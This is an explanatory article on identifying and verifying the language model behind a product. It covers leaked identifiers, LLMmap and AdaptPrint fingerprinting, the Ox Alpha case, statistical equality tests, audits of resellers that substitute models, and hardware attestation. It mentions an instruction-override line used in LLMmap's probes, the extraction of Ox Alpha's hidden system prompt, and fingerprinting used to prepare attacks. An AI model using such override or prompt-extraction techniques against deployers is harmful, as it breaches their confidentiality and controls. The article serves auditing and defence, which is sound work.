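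This evidence was stronger than a single screenshot because other users could repeat the test by sending a neutral message and an emotional one in the same conversation and comparing the two model names. But they could not tell from the names whether OpenAI had trained a separate model for emotional messages or had given GPT-5 different instructions.

An outsider can find stored logs without using the product. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek on the public internet, with no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, with users' chats, secret keys and details of the company's internal services in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. DeepSeek develops its own models and names them publicly, so revealing the model's identity was not the most serious part of the leak. The same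 mistake would be more damaging to a deployer that wanted to conceal its supplier. A log of model calls covers every customer and may go back months, while someone who intercepts traffic sees only their own requests. Such a log can also leak from a monitoring company or a gateway, even if the deployer's own product has no fault.

### What an identifier proves

The value of a model identifier as evidence depends on who chose it and why. Cursor's string was persuasive because it was plainly a working name for engineers, and an embarrassing one. It also followed the format used by Fireworks, the host, so there was probably no gateway between the two companies translating the name.

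Many identifiers are aliases. If a gateway translates an alias into the model's real name, someone who intercepts the traffic before that point sees only the alias. Different aliases can also refer to the same model. A developer who examined one popular coding extension found more than 25 models on its menu, but the server behind it accepted only three model names. Whichever model the developer selected, the gateway's headers contained the same internal model number and provider address. The headers were better evidence than the menu names because the gateway generated them from the connection it had used.

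A provider may point an undated alias such as gpt-4o to a newer version, so two logs recorded six months apart can show the same name for different models. Client code may also contain names for experiments that never reached users, or for models that the provider has retired. A name in the code shows only that a developer once put it there, and someone has to find it in a live request or a recent response to confirm that the product currently uses it.

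Forgery is harder to rule out. Anyone who controls a proxy can change what passes through it, and anyone can edit a screenshot, so Fynn's post alone would have been weak evidence. The tokenizer match, the patch and the admissions made it strong. A dishonest reseller can also make its server return whatever model name the customer paid for, and then only the answers themselves are independent evidence.

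When the name is genuine and refers to an open-weight model, people can find out much more about it. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token, and a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of 256,000 tokens. Cursor's users had only indirect access to Composer 2, but once they knew it came from Kimi K2.5, they could download that model. An attacker could test malicious prompts on Kimi K2.5 before trying them on Composer 2, as researchers did with the underlying model of an email assistant they attacked. The attacker could be less sure that the prompts would also work on Composer 2, because Cursor had changed the model so much.

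The technical report gives some idea of how much Composer 2 differs from Kimi K2.5, the model it was built on. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. This probably overstates Composer 2's advantage, because Cursor wrote the test and trained the model with the same tools that the test uses. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3 and Composer 2 scored 61.7 when Cursor ran both models. The gap is smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs in several programming languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 and Composer 2 scored 73.7 in Cursor's setup, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup. A customer who read the identifier and concluded that Cursor was selling Kimi K2.5 under another name would have been right about the model's origin and roughly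 right about its ability to repair software, but quite wrong about its performance on the work Cursor had trained it for.

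## Identifying a model from its answers

A user who finds no identifier can ask the model what it is. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried such questions on dozens of models in *LLMmap* and found the replies unreliable. Only a few models, mostly open-weight ones, gave a correct name or developer, and those usually gave just the family, such as Llama or Phi. Only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version.

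Many of the other models gave a wrong name. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and Upstage's SOLAR as GPT-3, while Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. Pasquini and colleagues attribute most of these errors to training data. Developers often train a model partly on text that other models wrote, usually OpenAI's, and the new model learns to introduce itself in the same words. A product that introduces itself as ChatGPT may therefore run on another company's model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

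The deployer can also assign a name in the system prompt, and the model will usually repeat it. A model name found in a leaked system prompt is better evidence than an ordinary reply, but the deployer may have invented the name or forgotten to update it after changing models.

Persistent questioning often fails to identify a model. In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) automated the process on 14 models. One model wrote questions and another graded each reply from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed, until a reply earned a 3 or the attempts ran out. The method named the right model 31.6% of the time. Its success rate was highest on Llama models, at about 41%, compared with about 10% on Claude and zero on Qwen.

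Fingerprinting compares a model's reply with known models' replies to the same question, so a wrong reply is still useful if the model gives it consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini's reply that it is GPT-4 distinguishes it from the larger Phi-3-medium, which correctly answers "Phi".

### LLMmap's eight questions

LLMmap was the first published program to identify the model inside a product purely from its answers to questions. Its name comes from Nmap, a tool that identifies a computer's operating system from the computer's replies to unusual network messages.

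A good question for identifying a model should, on average, get very different answers from different models. Each model's own answers should vary little on average when its settings change, including the system prompt and temperature. Asking for the capital of France fails the first condition because different models will give the same answer, and asking for a poem fails the second because one model will write many different poems.

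Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising questions, some written by hand and some with ChatGPT. They then built a set by repeatedly adding the question that most improved accuracy, and stopped at eight.

| Kind of question | Questions in the final set | What separates the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | who created the model; which model it is | the name it gives, true or false, or the way it declines |
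| Harmful request | how to build a bomb | the wording of the refusal |
| Facts about training | the size of the training data; its cutoff date | figures that are often invented but typical of one version |
| Settled public matters | whether climate change is a pressing issue; whether 9/11 was real | the phrasing of a fairly long, predictable answer |
| Mixed languages | a greeting in French, English and Spanish | the language of the reply |

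The harmful request works well because developers train models to refuse such requests whatever the system prompt says, so the refusal hardly changes from one product to the next. Answers to identity questions depend much more on the system prompt, so the researchers added text telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This raised accuracy by 4% in the example they give.

LLMmap turns the eight answers into a *signature*, a list of 384 numbers. An existing language tool first converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and style. For each question-answer pair, LLMmap joins the two lists and compresses them to 384 numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight compressed lists into the signature. The network has about 8 million parameters and runs on an ordinary computer.

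To train it, the researchers simulated products by running each of 42 model versions under 75 combinations of system prompt, temperature and other settings, and recording the answers. Some of these products used *retrieval*, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the request, and others told the model to reason step by step. The researchers then tested it on system prompts and templates that had not appeared in training.

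LLMmap identified the right version 95.3% of the time using all eight questions, compared with about 2% for guessing. Three questions were enough for 90% accuracy. The main exception was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which LLMmap identified about 85% of the time and tended to confuse with models that other companies had made from it.

The result for products that use retrieval is less certain than the overall result suggests. About 80% of the settings used neither retrieval nor step-by-step reasoning, so LLMmap could have done noticeably worse on products that use either one without lowering the average much. The researchers also ran every test on products they had set up themselves. In one demonstration, they installed a copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chat product, running a version of Phi-3-mini. LLMmap ranked the correct version first, and the researchers then used their own copy of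 that model to prepare an attack on the product.

### When the model is not on the list

The 95.3% figure applies to a *closed* list, where the right answer is always one of the 42 versions. In practice the list is *open*, since a product may run a model that nobody has recorded. For this case, Pasquini and colleagues trained a second form of LLMmap to give similar signatures to answers from the same model and different signatures to answers from different models. It identifies a product's model by finding the nearest signature in a database. Anyone can add a new model to the database without retraining the network.

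The nearest signature may still belong to the wrong model. Suppose a signature has two numbers instead of 384, and the database contains models A, B and C. A product's answers produce the signature (0.8, 0.6). LLMmap uses *cosine distance*, which for signatures whose squared numbers add up to 1, like this one, is 1 minus the sum of the products of numbers in the same position.

| Model | Signature | Distance from (0.8, 0.6) |
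|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 0.20 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 − (0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.40 |

B is clearly the nearest, but the product runs D, a new model from the same company that isn't in the database. If someone adds D with a signature close to (0.8, 0.6), the same answers will match D.

One remedy is to reject any match beyond a certain distance. A limit of 0.05 would still accept the match with B here. A limit of 0.03 would reject it, but would also reject products that do run on B if their system prompts had shifted their answers a little. Pasquini and colleagues found that typical distances varied too much between models for any single limit to work. They instead trained a classifier on six statistics of the distances to every model in the database, such as the mean, the minimum and the variance. In a test on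 ten new models, it correctly judged whether the database contained the model about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The open version was also less accurate when the database did contain the right model. It scored 91% on models used in training and 81% when a model was left out of training and added to the database afterwards. The 81% figure is a better guide to everyday use, because new models appear far more often than anyone retrains the network.

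### Ordinary answers and adaptive questions

LLMmap's questions would be unusual in a product such as a shopping assistant, and some products do not let outsiders choose the question. Pasquini and colleagues found that everyday requests could also identify a model, though less efficiently. With 30 random prompts, such as requests to recommend a film or list news websites, LLMmap reached about 90% accuracy on its closed list.

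Bhardwaj and Mishra developed this idea into a *hybrid* method, which combines LLMmap's active questions with passive observation of ordinary answers. They collected answers from 14 models to 5,000 everyday prompts and trained a text classifier to name the model from the answer alone. They then compared the methods on 1,000 simulated products.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Automated questioning about identity | 31.6% |
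| LLMmap | 74.4% |
| Passive observation | 79.4% |
| LLMmap and passive observation | 86.5% |

The combined method takes a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. If LLMmap gives model X 55% and model Y 45%, while the passive classifier gives X 20% and Y 80%, equal weights produce 62.5% for Y. The average is more accurate than either method alone because the two tend to fail on different models. LLMmap reached only 70% on Qwen, compared with 87% for the passive classifier, but did slightly better than the classifier on Mixtral.

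On its own, LLMmap scored about 21 points lower than its inventors had reported, even though it had fewer models to choose from. Bhardwaj and Mishra wrote their own system prompts, trained LLMmap on answers generated at temperatures up to 0.5, and tested it at higher temperatures. The drop suggests that LLMmap depends on training on settings similar to the product's. Many of the combined method's errors were probably between versions in the same family, because it scored at least 92% on every family, which is higher than its overall accuracy.

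Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, published in August, replaced the fixed questions altogether. Their method starts with a question suited to the product, which another language model writes. The question should have a fairly stable answer without being trivial. A shopping assistant might have to weigh several needs against each other, for instance. AdaptPrint then compares the product with each candidate model in three ways:

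- It puts the same question to the candidate and compares the two answers.
- It gives the candidate the beginning of the product's answer, asks it to continue, and compares the continuation with what the product actually wrote. It does this from three different points and keeps the best two scores.
- It writes a follow-up question based on the product's answer, puts it to both, and shows the candidate the earlier exchange.

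The last two comparisons are based on the idea that a model will continue its own text more faithfully than another model's. In a preliminary test with four models, Li and colleagues found that each generally assigned the highest probability to its own answers. A long passage of the product's text also partly makes up for not having the hidden system prompt, because it gives the candidate some of the context that shaped the original answer.

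AdaptPrint scores each comparison on meaning and on shared short sequences of words, weighted equally, and chooses the candidate with the highest total. Li and colleagues tested it on 12 models, each under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. With three starting questions, it ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and among the top five in 92.1%. LLMmap ranked the right model first in 36.6% of cases. With only one starting question, AdaptPrint did so in 56% to 66%.

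The 44-point gap exaggerates AdaptPrint's advantage. LLMmap's reference answers in that comparison came from a single general system prompt, although its inventors recommend averaging over many. When Li and colleagues used answers collected under the other system prompts and reduced the candidates to 12, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint to 87.0%, a gap of about 30 points. AdaptPrint's questions were also better at passing a filter for off-topic questions, which rejected only 3 of its 54 in their test, compared with 133 of LLMmap's 144.

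AdaptPrint struggles with long-winded models. It often failed to recognise Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 because the many extra phrases in longer answers lower the score for shared wording. A different measure of overlap corrected most of those errors but cut accuracy across all models to 32.4%. AdaptPrint also assumes that one model handles the whole exchange, which may be false if the product sends different requests to different models.

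For open lists, AdaptPrint accepts its first choice only if it leads the second by a set margin. A wider margin catches more unknown models but discards more correct answers. The rule should work well when an unknown model resembles several candidates about equally. It protects less well against a new version of a known model. In the example above, B was closer than A by 0.16, so such a rule would probably have accepted B.

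### Fine-tuned models

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. It can change the answers that fingerprinting relies on, and how much they change depends on the training.

Pasquini and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five models that others had fine-tuned from it. The closest to the original was a version with its refusals removed, which answered harmful requests differently but most of LLMmap's other questions much as before. The most distant was UltraMedical, a version trained on medical data. Its refusals were worded differently, and its answers named OpenAI as its developer, which was particularly misleading because answers from Llama models normally name Meta or Llama.

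Li and colleagues measured accuracy directly, but on a small scale. They tested two models fine-tuned from the same Llama model, one for reasoning and one for medicine, at six sampling settings each. AdaptPrint ranked the original Llama first in 8 of the 12 tests and among the top five in 11. Both models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the result may not hold for more extensive fine-tuning.

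A tester may therefore mistake a lightly fine-tuned model for its parent, as LLMmap did with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and its relatives. If the fine-tuning was heavy, the tester may miss the connection altogether. Cursor trained Composer 2 so heavily that its answers might not have revealed that it was built on Kimi K2.5. The tokenizer is more durable evidence because developers usually keep it when they train an existing model further, as Cursor did.

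### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access models from many providers. On its *Ox Alpha* page, OpenRouter said that the third party that had developed the model and was running it had "chosen to remain anonymous during this preview". Developers could call Ox Alpha through an API, which let them change the temperature and read token counts and error messages.

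They also had a recent precedent. In February, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) had used token counts to trace another anonymous model, Pony Alpha, to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. OpenRouter later labelled Pony Alpha an early test version of GLM-5, according to 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). Xiaomi and Ant Group had also tested models anonymously on OpenRouter, so Z.ai was a natural candidate but not the only one.

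Asking Ox Alpha directly did not help at first, because its system prompt told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes how the company obtained that prompt, which did not name the real model. When DEJAN sent the prompt back as an ordinary message, the model rejected what it called a false identity and replied that it was GLM, made by Z.ai. This alone was weak evidence, since a model trained on GLM's answers could have given the same reply.

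DEJAN also compared Ox Alpha's writing with that of known models by using gzip, a common program for compressing files. Such programs save space by storing repeated phrases only once, so two similar texts take up less space together than two unrelated ones. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

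Suppose two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately. If they compress to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is 0.75, and if they compress to 1,500, it is about 0.42. DEJAN's nearest match was again GLM.

Most of the public argument was about the tokenizer. Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a tester can send an unusual string, read the token count reported in the response, and compare it with the counts from known tokenizers. The hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens each time, so the tester can remove its effect by subtracting one count from another.

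Some people initially drew the wrong conclusion from this evidence. On 22 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the leading theory was Z.ai, but that a rival analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* traces the Microsoft theory to testers who took the tokenizer for cl100k_base, an OpenAI vocabulary. Сизов (2026) noted in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* that the technology site Wccftech had changed its guess from GLM to MAI, and Reddit users disagreed over whether the model was Chinese.

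Tokenizers with similar vocabularies can give identical token counts for ordinary English, so a useful test has to include text they split differently. On 24 August the research firm CTGT published a test with eleven probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji. All eleven counts matched the GLM-5 series, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. A larger community test, summarised by Tabbit, found that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on 50 of 50 strings. The next closest model listed, Xiaomi's MiMo, matched on 18.

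CTGT had further evidence from the way the service behaved:

- It accepted temperatures only up to 1.0, which fitted Z.ai's documented range and ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- Users could not turn off the model's reasoning, as with other recent GLM models.
- One error message, about incorrect role information, was the same as on Z.ai's own servers.

The error message and the temperature limit are evidence of who hosted the model, and they would probably have been different with another host. The tokenizer is evidence about the model itself, but another developer could have reused it. All three are unlikely to have pointed to Z.ai by chance. CTGT also noticed that five of 76 answers on sensitive subjects opened in the style of Chinese official statements. That added little, because the same style is common in the data used to train Chinese models.

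Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was a GLM model. Some users had correctly named Z.ai, but others had switched their guess to Microsoft.

Users were much less successful at identifying the version. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token. The earlier GLM-5.2 has 744 billion and uses 40 billion. One user on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, wrote that they had used Ox Alpha for extensive coding work and taken it for GLM 5.5. Checking the tokenizer could not have corrected that mistake, because different GLM versions were likely to share one, as davedean had pointed out in February.

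Answers can sometimes distinguish versions of a model that share a tokenizer. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GLM 5 answered 42 in all 28 trials in *GLM 5 Behavioral Fingerprint*, and GLM 5.2 did so in 25 of 29 trials in *GLM 5.2 Behavioral Fingerprint*. But GLM 5 most often named blue as its favourite colour, while GLM 5.2 most often named cerulean. Testers can use such differences only if someone has already recorded answers from the version in question. Outsiders had no labelled answers from GLM-5.3-Flash until Z.ai released it under its own name.

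## Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Testers trying to name Ox Alpha were doing *identification*, in which any known model could be the answer. A customer who pays for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, only needs to know whether the service really runs that model. Checking this is called *verification*.

To verify a service's claim, the tester collects answers from the service and from a trustworthy copy of the claimed model, called the *reference*, and checks whether the same model could have produced both. This doesn't require a list of candidate models. The standard is stricter than for fingerprinting, because a good fingerprint still identifies a model after small changes, and a customer who paid for the original may want to know about those changes.

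*Model substitution* means serving a different model from the one the service names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons a provider might do this. A smaller model costs less to run, and so does a *quantized* version, in which the provider has rounded the model's parameters to save memory. A provider may also divert requests to another version when the requested one is overloaded. The paper counts all of these as substitution if the service still claims to run the original.

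They define an honest service in terms of probabilities. If P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the service does, then an honest service has

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

for every prompt the customer might send. Nobody can check every prompt, so a tester has to work from samples.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a statistical test for whether a service runs the model it names. The tester repeatedly sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the named model, at the same temperature. Answers vary by chance, so even a service running the named model will rarely match the reference word for word. The test therefore compares the two sets of answers as a whole.

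It first measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates a distance between the sets:

D = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Statisticians call this kind of distance a *maximum mean discrepancy*. If one model produced both sets, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so D should be close to zero.

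Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers with "a blue car" and "a blue bus". Within each set, the two answers agree on two words. Between the sets, two of the four pairs agree on one word and the other two agree on none, an average of 0.5. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

A distance of 3 might be due to chance. To check, the tester can pool the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. The *p-value* is the proportion of these random divisions that give a distance at least as large as the real one. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, which here give distances of 3, 0 and −3, so the p-value is one third, much too high to accuse the service of running a different model. With hundreds of answers, the p-value can be much lower. The tester rejects the claim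 that the models are the same if the p-value is below a chosen limit, often 0.05.

Gao and colleagues found that counting matches by position needed fewer samples than the alternatives they tried, which included comparing every shared string of tokens, even though one extra word at the start of an answer shifts everything after it. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a real change about three times in four. The changes included several forms of quantization and a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of rounding.

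The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected every swap between models from different families and about three quarters of the swaps tested within the Llama family.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial *endpoints*, network addresses that accept requests for a model, at nine companies offering Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published parameters at two common levels of precision, and failed it only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies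 that disclosed changes likely to affect their answers. Gao and colleagues declared that their co-author Liang had co-founded Together AI, and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

### What a rejection or a pass shows

A rejection is evidence that the service's answers to the chosen prompts follow a different distribution from the reference's. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be another model, quantization, a watermark, fine-tuning or a wrongly implemented temperature setting. It also doesn't show that the answers are worse. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance between the two distributions and the difference in accuracy.

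Even an honest provider may fail the test because its inference software differs from the tester's. Cai and colleagues ran two open-weight models themselves at temperature zero, which should remove randomness, and sent the same 100 requests to commercial services. None of the services' outputs exactly matched their own.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, especially if the provider expects to be tested. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a quantized model. When that model produced 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly reject an honest service. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantized version. That is much worse than Gao and colleagues reported, and the difference remains unexplained.

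Cai and colleagues found that other text-based checks were no better at detecting quantization. Classifiers that can tell different models apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing when one model was a quantized copy of the other. Quantization also hardly changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

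### An audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) applied both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing to resellers of models such as GPT-5. OpenAI and other providers don't sell to some countries, including China, and their prices are high for students and small laboratories, so some users turn to unofficial resellers. These resellers accept requests in OpenAI's format and charge for access through their own accounts, without documenting where the requests go.

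To find such resellers, Zhang and colleagues started with the published code of papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 used an unofficial reseller. They searched GitHub for these resellers' addresses, then for any new ones they found, and identified 17 resellers used in 187 papers. Journals or peer-reviewed conferences had accepted 116 of these papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up the audit.

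Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H, using the official services as the reference. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed LLMmap's check because the nearest match was a different model. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model, but at a distance more than 1.25 times that of the official service.

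| Model sold | Nearest match at A | Nearest match at E | Nearest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | correct |
| GPT-5-mini | correct, but distant | correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | correct, but distant | correct | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | correct | correct | correct |
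| DeepSeek-Chat | an earlier DeepSeek-V3 | correct, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Six of the 11 mismatches could be attempts to save money, since the match was a small open-weight model or a version that does not reason before answering. The other five are harder to explain that way. A reseller gains nothing by supplying GPT-4o to a customer who paid for GPT-4o-mini, or GPT-5 to one who paid for GPT-5-mini. Some of the five may be errors by LLMmap or careless labelling by the reseller.

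The GLM-4-9B matches are also doubtful, partly because they were distant. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the two endpoints sold as GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service. A model with 9 billion parameters is very unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 in mathematics, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tests. The resellers may have used a stronger model that was not in the database, or sent only some requests to a substitute.

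The largest fall in accuracy occurred at endpoints that had passed the identity check. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of the medical exam questions in MedQA correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified the resellers' model as Gemini-2.5-flash. On a legal test, accuracy was 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers than through the official service.

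Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money, which would explain why the fingerprint survived. But a loss of reasoning should have been especially noticeable on the mathematics problems, and Model Equality Testing found no significant difference on them for this model at any of the three resellers. The near-identical falls suggest a common cause, possibly a shared supplier.

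Across all models and sets of questions, Model Equality Testing rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons, 19 of them at reseller A, 14 at H and 7 at E. Zhang and colleagues also compared how much response times and token counts varied at each endpoint and at the official service, using two benchmarks and making 48 comparisons for each measure. Response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's in 17 cases, all involving Gemini or DeepSeek models. Token counts varied more than twice as much in ten cases and less than 0.8 times as much in another ten. This lower variation, mostly in GPT models, might mean that a supplier was cutting answers short. Switching between models could make response times irregular, but so could retries or an overloaded intermediary.

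Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with a particular substitute "supports but does not prove" that the reseller was running that model. Nor does a match show that the reseller meant to deceive anyone, because the reseller's own supplier may have made the substitution. Their results apply only to the three resellers they tested, in the months they tested them, and not to the other 14.

### How often a failed check is right

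Zhang and colleagues measured how often the two methods err by setting up six endpoints of their own, three running the model they named and three running a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint in 3% of checks and missed a substitute in 5%. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%.

A false-alarm rate of 3% doesn't mean that a failed check is right 97% of the time, because that also depends on how common substitution is. If s is the proportion of endpoints that substitute, the probability that an endpoint failing LLMmap's check really does so is

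0.95s / (0.95s + 0.03(1 − s))

The table applies this to 2,000 endpoints at two substitution rates. The higher rate is close to the share that failed in the audit.

| | 10% substitute | 45% substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting endpoints | 200 | 900 |
| Substituting endpoints that fail | 190 | 855 |
| Honest endpoints | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| Honest endpoints that fail | 54 | 33 |
| Failed checks that are right | 78% | 96% |

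Customers should therefore be slower to believe a failed check on a well-established provider, where substitution is presumably rare, than one on an anonymous reseller. Checking with a second method helps. If the two methods' errors were independent, about 98% of endpoints that failed both checks would be running a substitute model, even if only 10% of all endpoints were. In practice, an unusual system prompt could make an endpoint running the named model fail both, so the true figure is probably lower.

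The 3% false-alarm rate may also be too low for real services. Zhang and colleagues knew how their own endpoints worked and tested only three kinds of substitution. When Bhardwaj and Mishra tried LLMmap with unfamiliar prompts and temperatures, it misidentified the model about a quarter of the time. If the false-alarm rate were 15%, and 10% of endpoints ran a substitute model, only 41% of the endpoints that failed the check would be running a substitute.

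### The allegation against DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused two rival developers of substitution. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude Opus, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

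Anthropic says DeepSeek was more selective, searching incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and relaying some of those users' requests to Opus. Anthropic also says the developers in both cases kept exchanges with Claude to train their own models, so they had a reason to substitute Claude even if it didn't save money.

Anthropic also gives much larger totals of over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These totals cover all the activity Anthropic attributed to each company's efforts to copy Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges began as a customer's request, though Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, describes them as user inputs.

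The evidence came from the model's provider, Anthropic, which could see requests arriving at Claude that people had written for Kimi or DeepSeek. These requests included surveillance data from Chengdu and login details for a Russian government database. The users saw only an answer under the name they expected. Even a reply identifying the model as Claude would have proved little, because models often give the wrong name.

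A user might have found the substitution by testing, since both companies publish the parameters of models that could serve as a reference. If Anthropic's account is right, the tester would have had to send the prompts through one of the coding tools, because prompts sent directly to DeepSeek would have reached DeepSeek's own model. Testing Moonshot would have been difficult if it relayed only a small share of its traffic. Anthropic doesn't say how much it relayed.

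Anthropic says it attributed the activity to the companies with high confidence, but its account of the two cases doesn't explain how it traced the requests to them. Anthropic also competes with both companies and had already accused them, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), of copying Claude. The details are specific enough to take seriously, but nobody outside Anthropic has published evidence that confirms them.

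Dellinger's article contains no reply from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Before the routing allegation, China had rejected an American claim that Moonshot used Anthropic's technology illegally, as The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported in July.

China's internet regulator opened an inquiry in response to the new allegation, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Dellinger adds that officials questioned executives from several Chinese AI companies before concentrating on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The inquiry was still under way as of 22 September, with no reported findings. It concerns whether the two companies exposed users' data to a foreign firm. A finding that they did would support Anthropic's account, because the data could hardly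 have reached Claude in this way unless the companies had forwarded the requests.

### Hardware-backed proof

A provider can offer customers proof of which model ran. Cai and colleagues consider the most robust method to be a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if any part of the software or the model's parameters changes, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. The customer then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the model.

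Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support this protection, and it slows them only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one such chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced the chip's output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. The delay before the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output speed fell by about 15%, but commercial services usually handle many requests at once.

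Customers could use attestation to catch a provider that mixes in a cheaper model or behaves well only during tests, provided that they check the proof for every connection. They would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the software has to be open to inspection for the hash to be of much use. Anyone can calculate the expected hash of an open-weight model's parameters, but customers of a closed model have to get it from the provider. A matching hash then shows that the model is the same one as last week, or the one an auditor examined, but customers still have to trust the provider about which model it is.

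The proof goes to whoever connects to the protected machine. In a product built on a rented model, that is normally the deployer, so users benefit only if the deployer passes the proof on in a form they can check. The proof might not have prevented the fall in Gemini's MedQA score, because the hash would still have been correct if a reseller had reduced the model's reasoning through an ordinary setting in the request.

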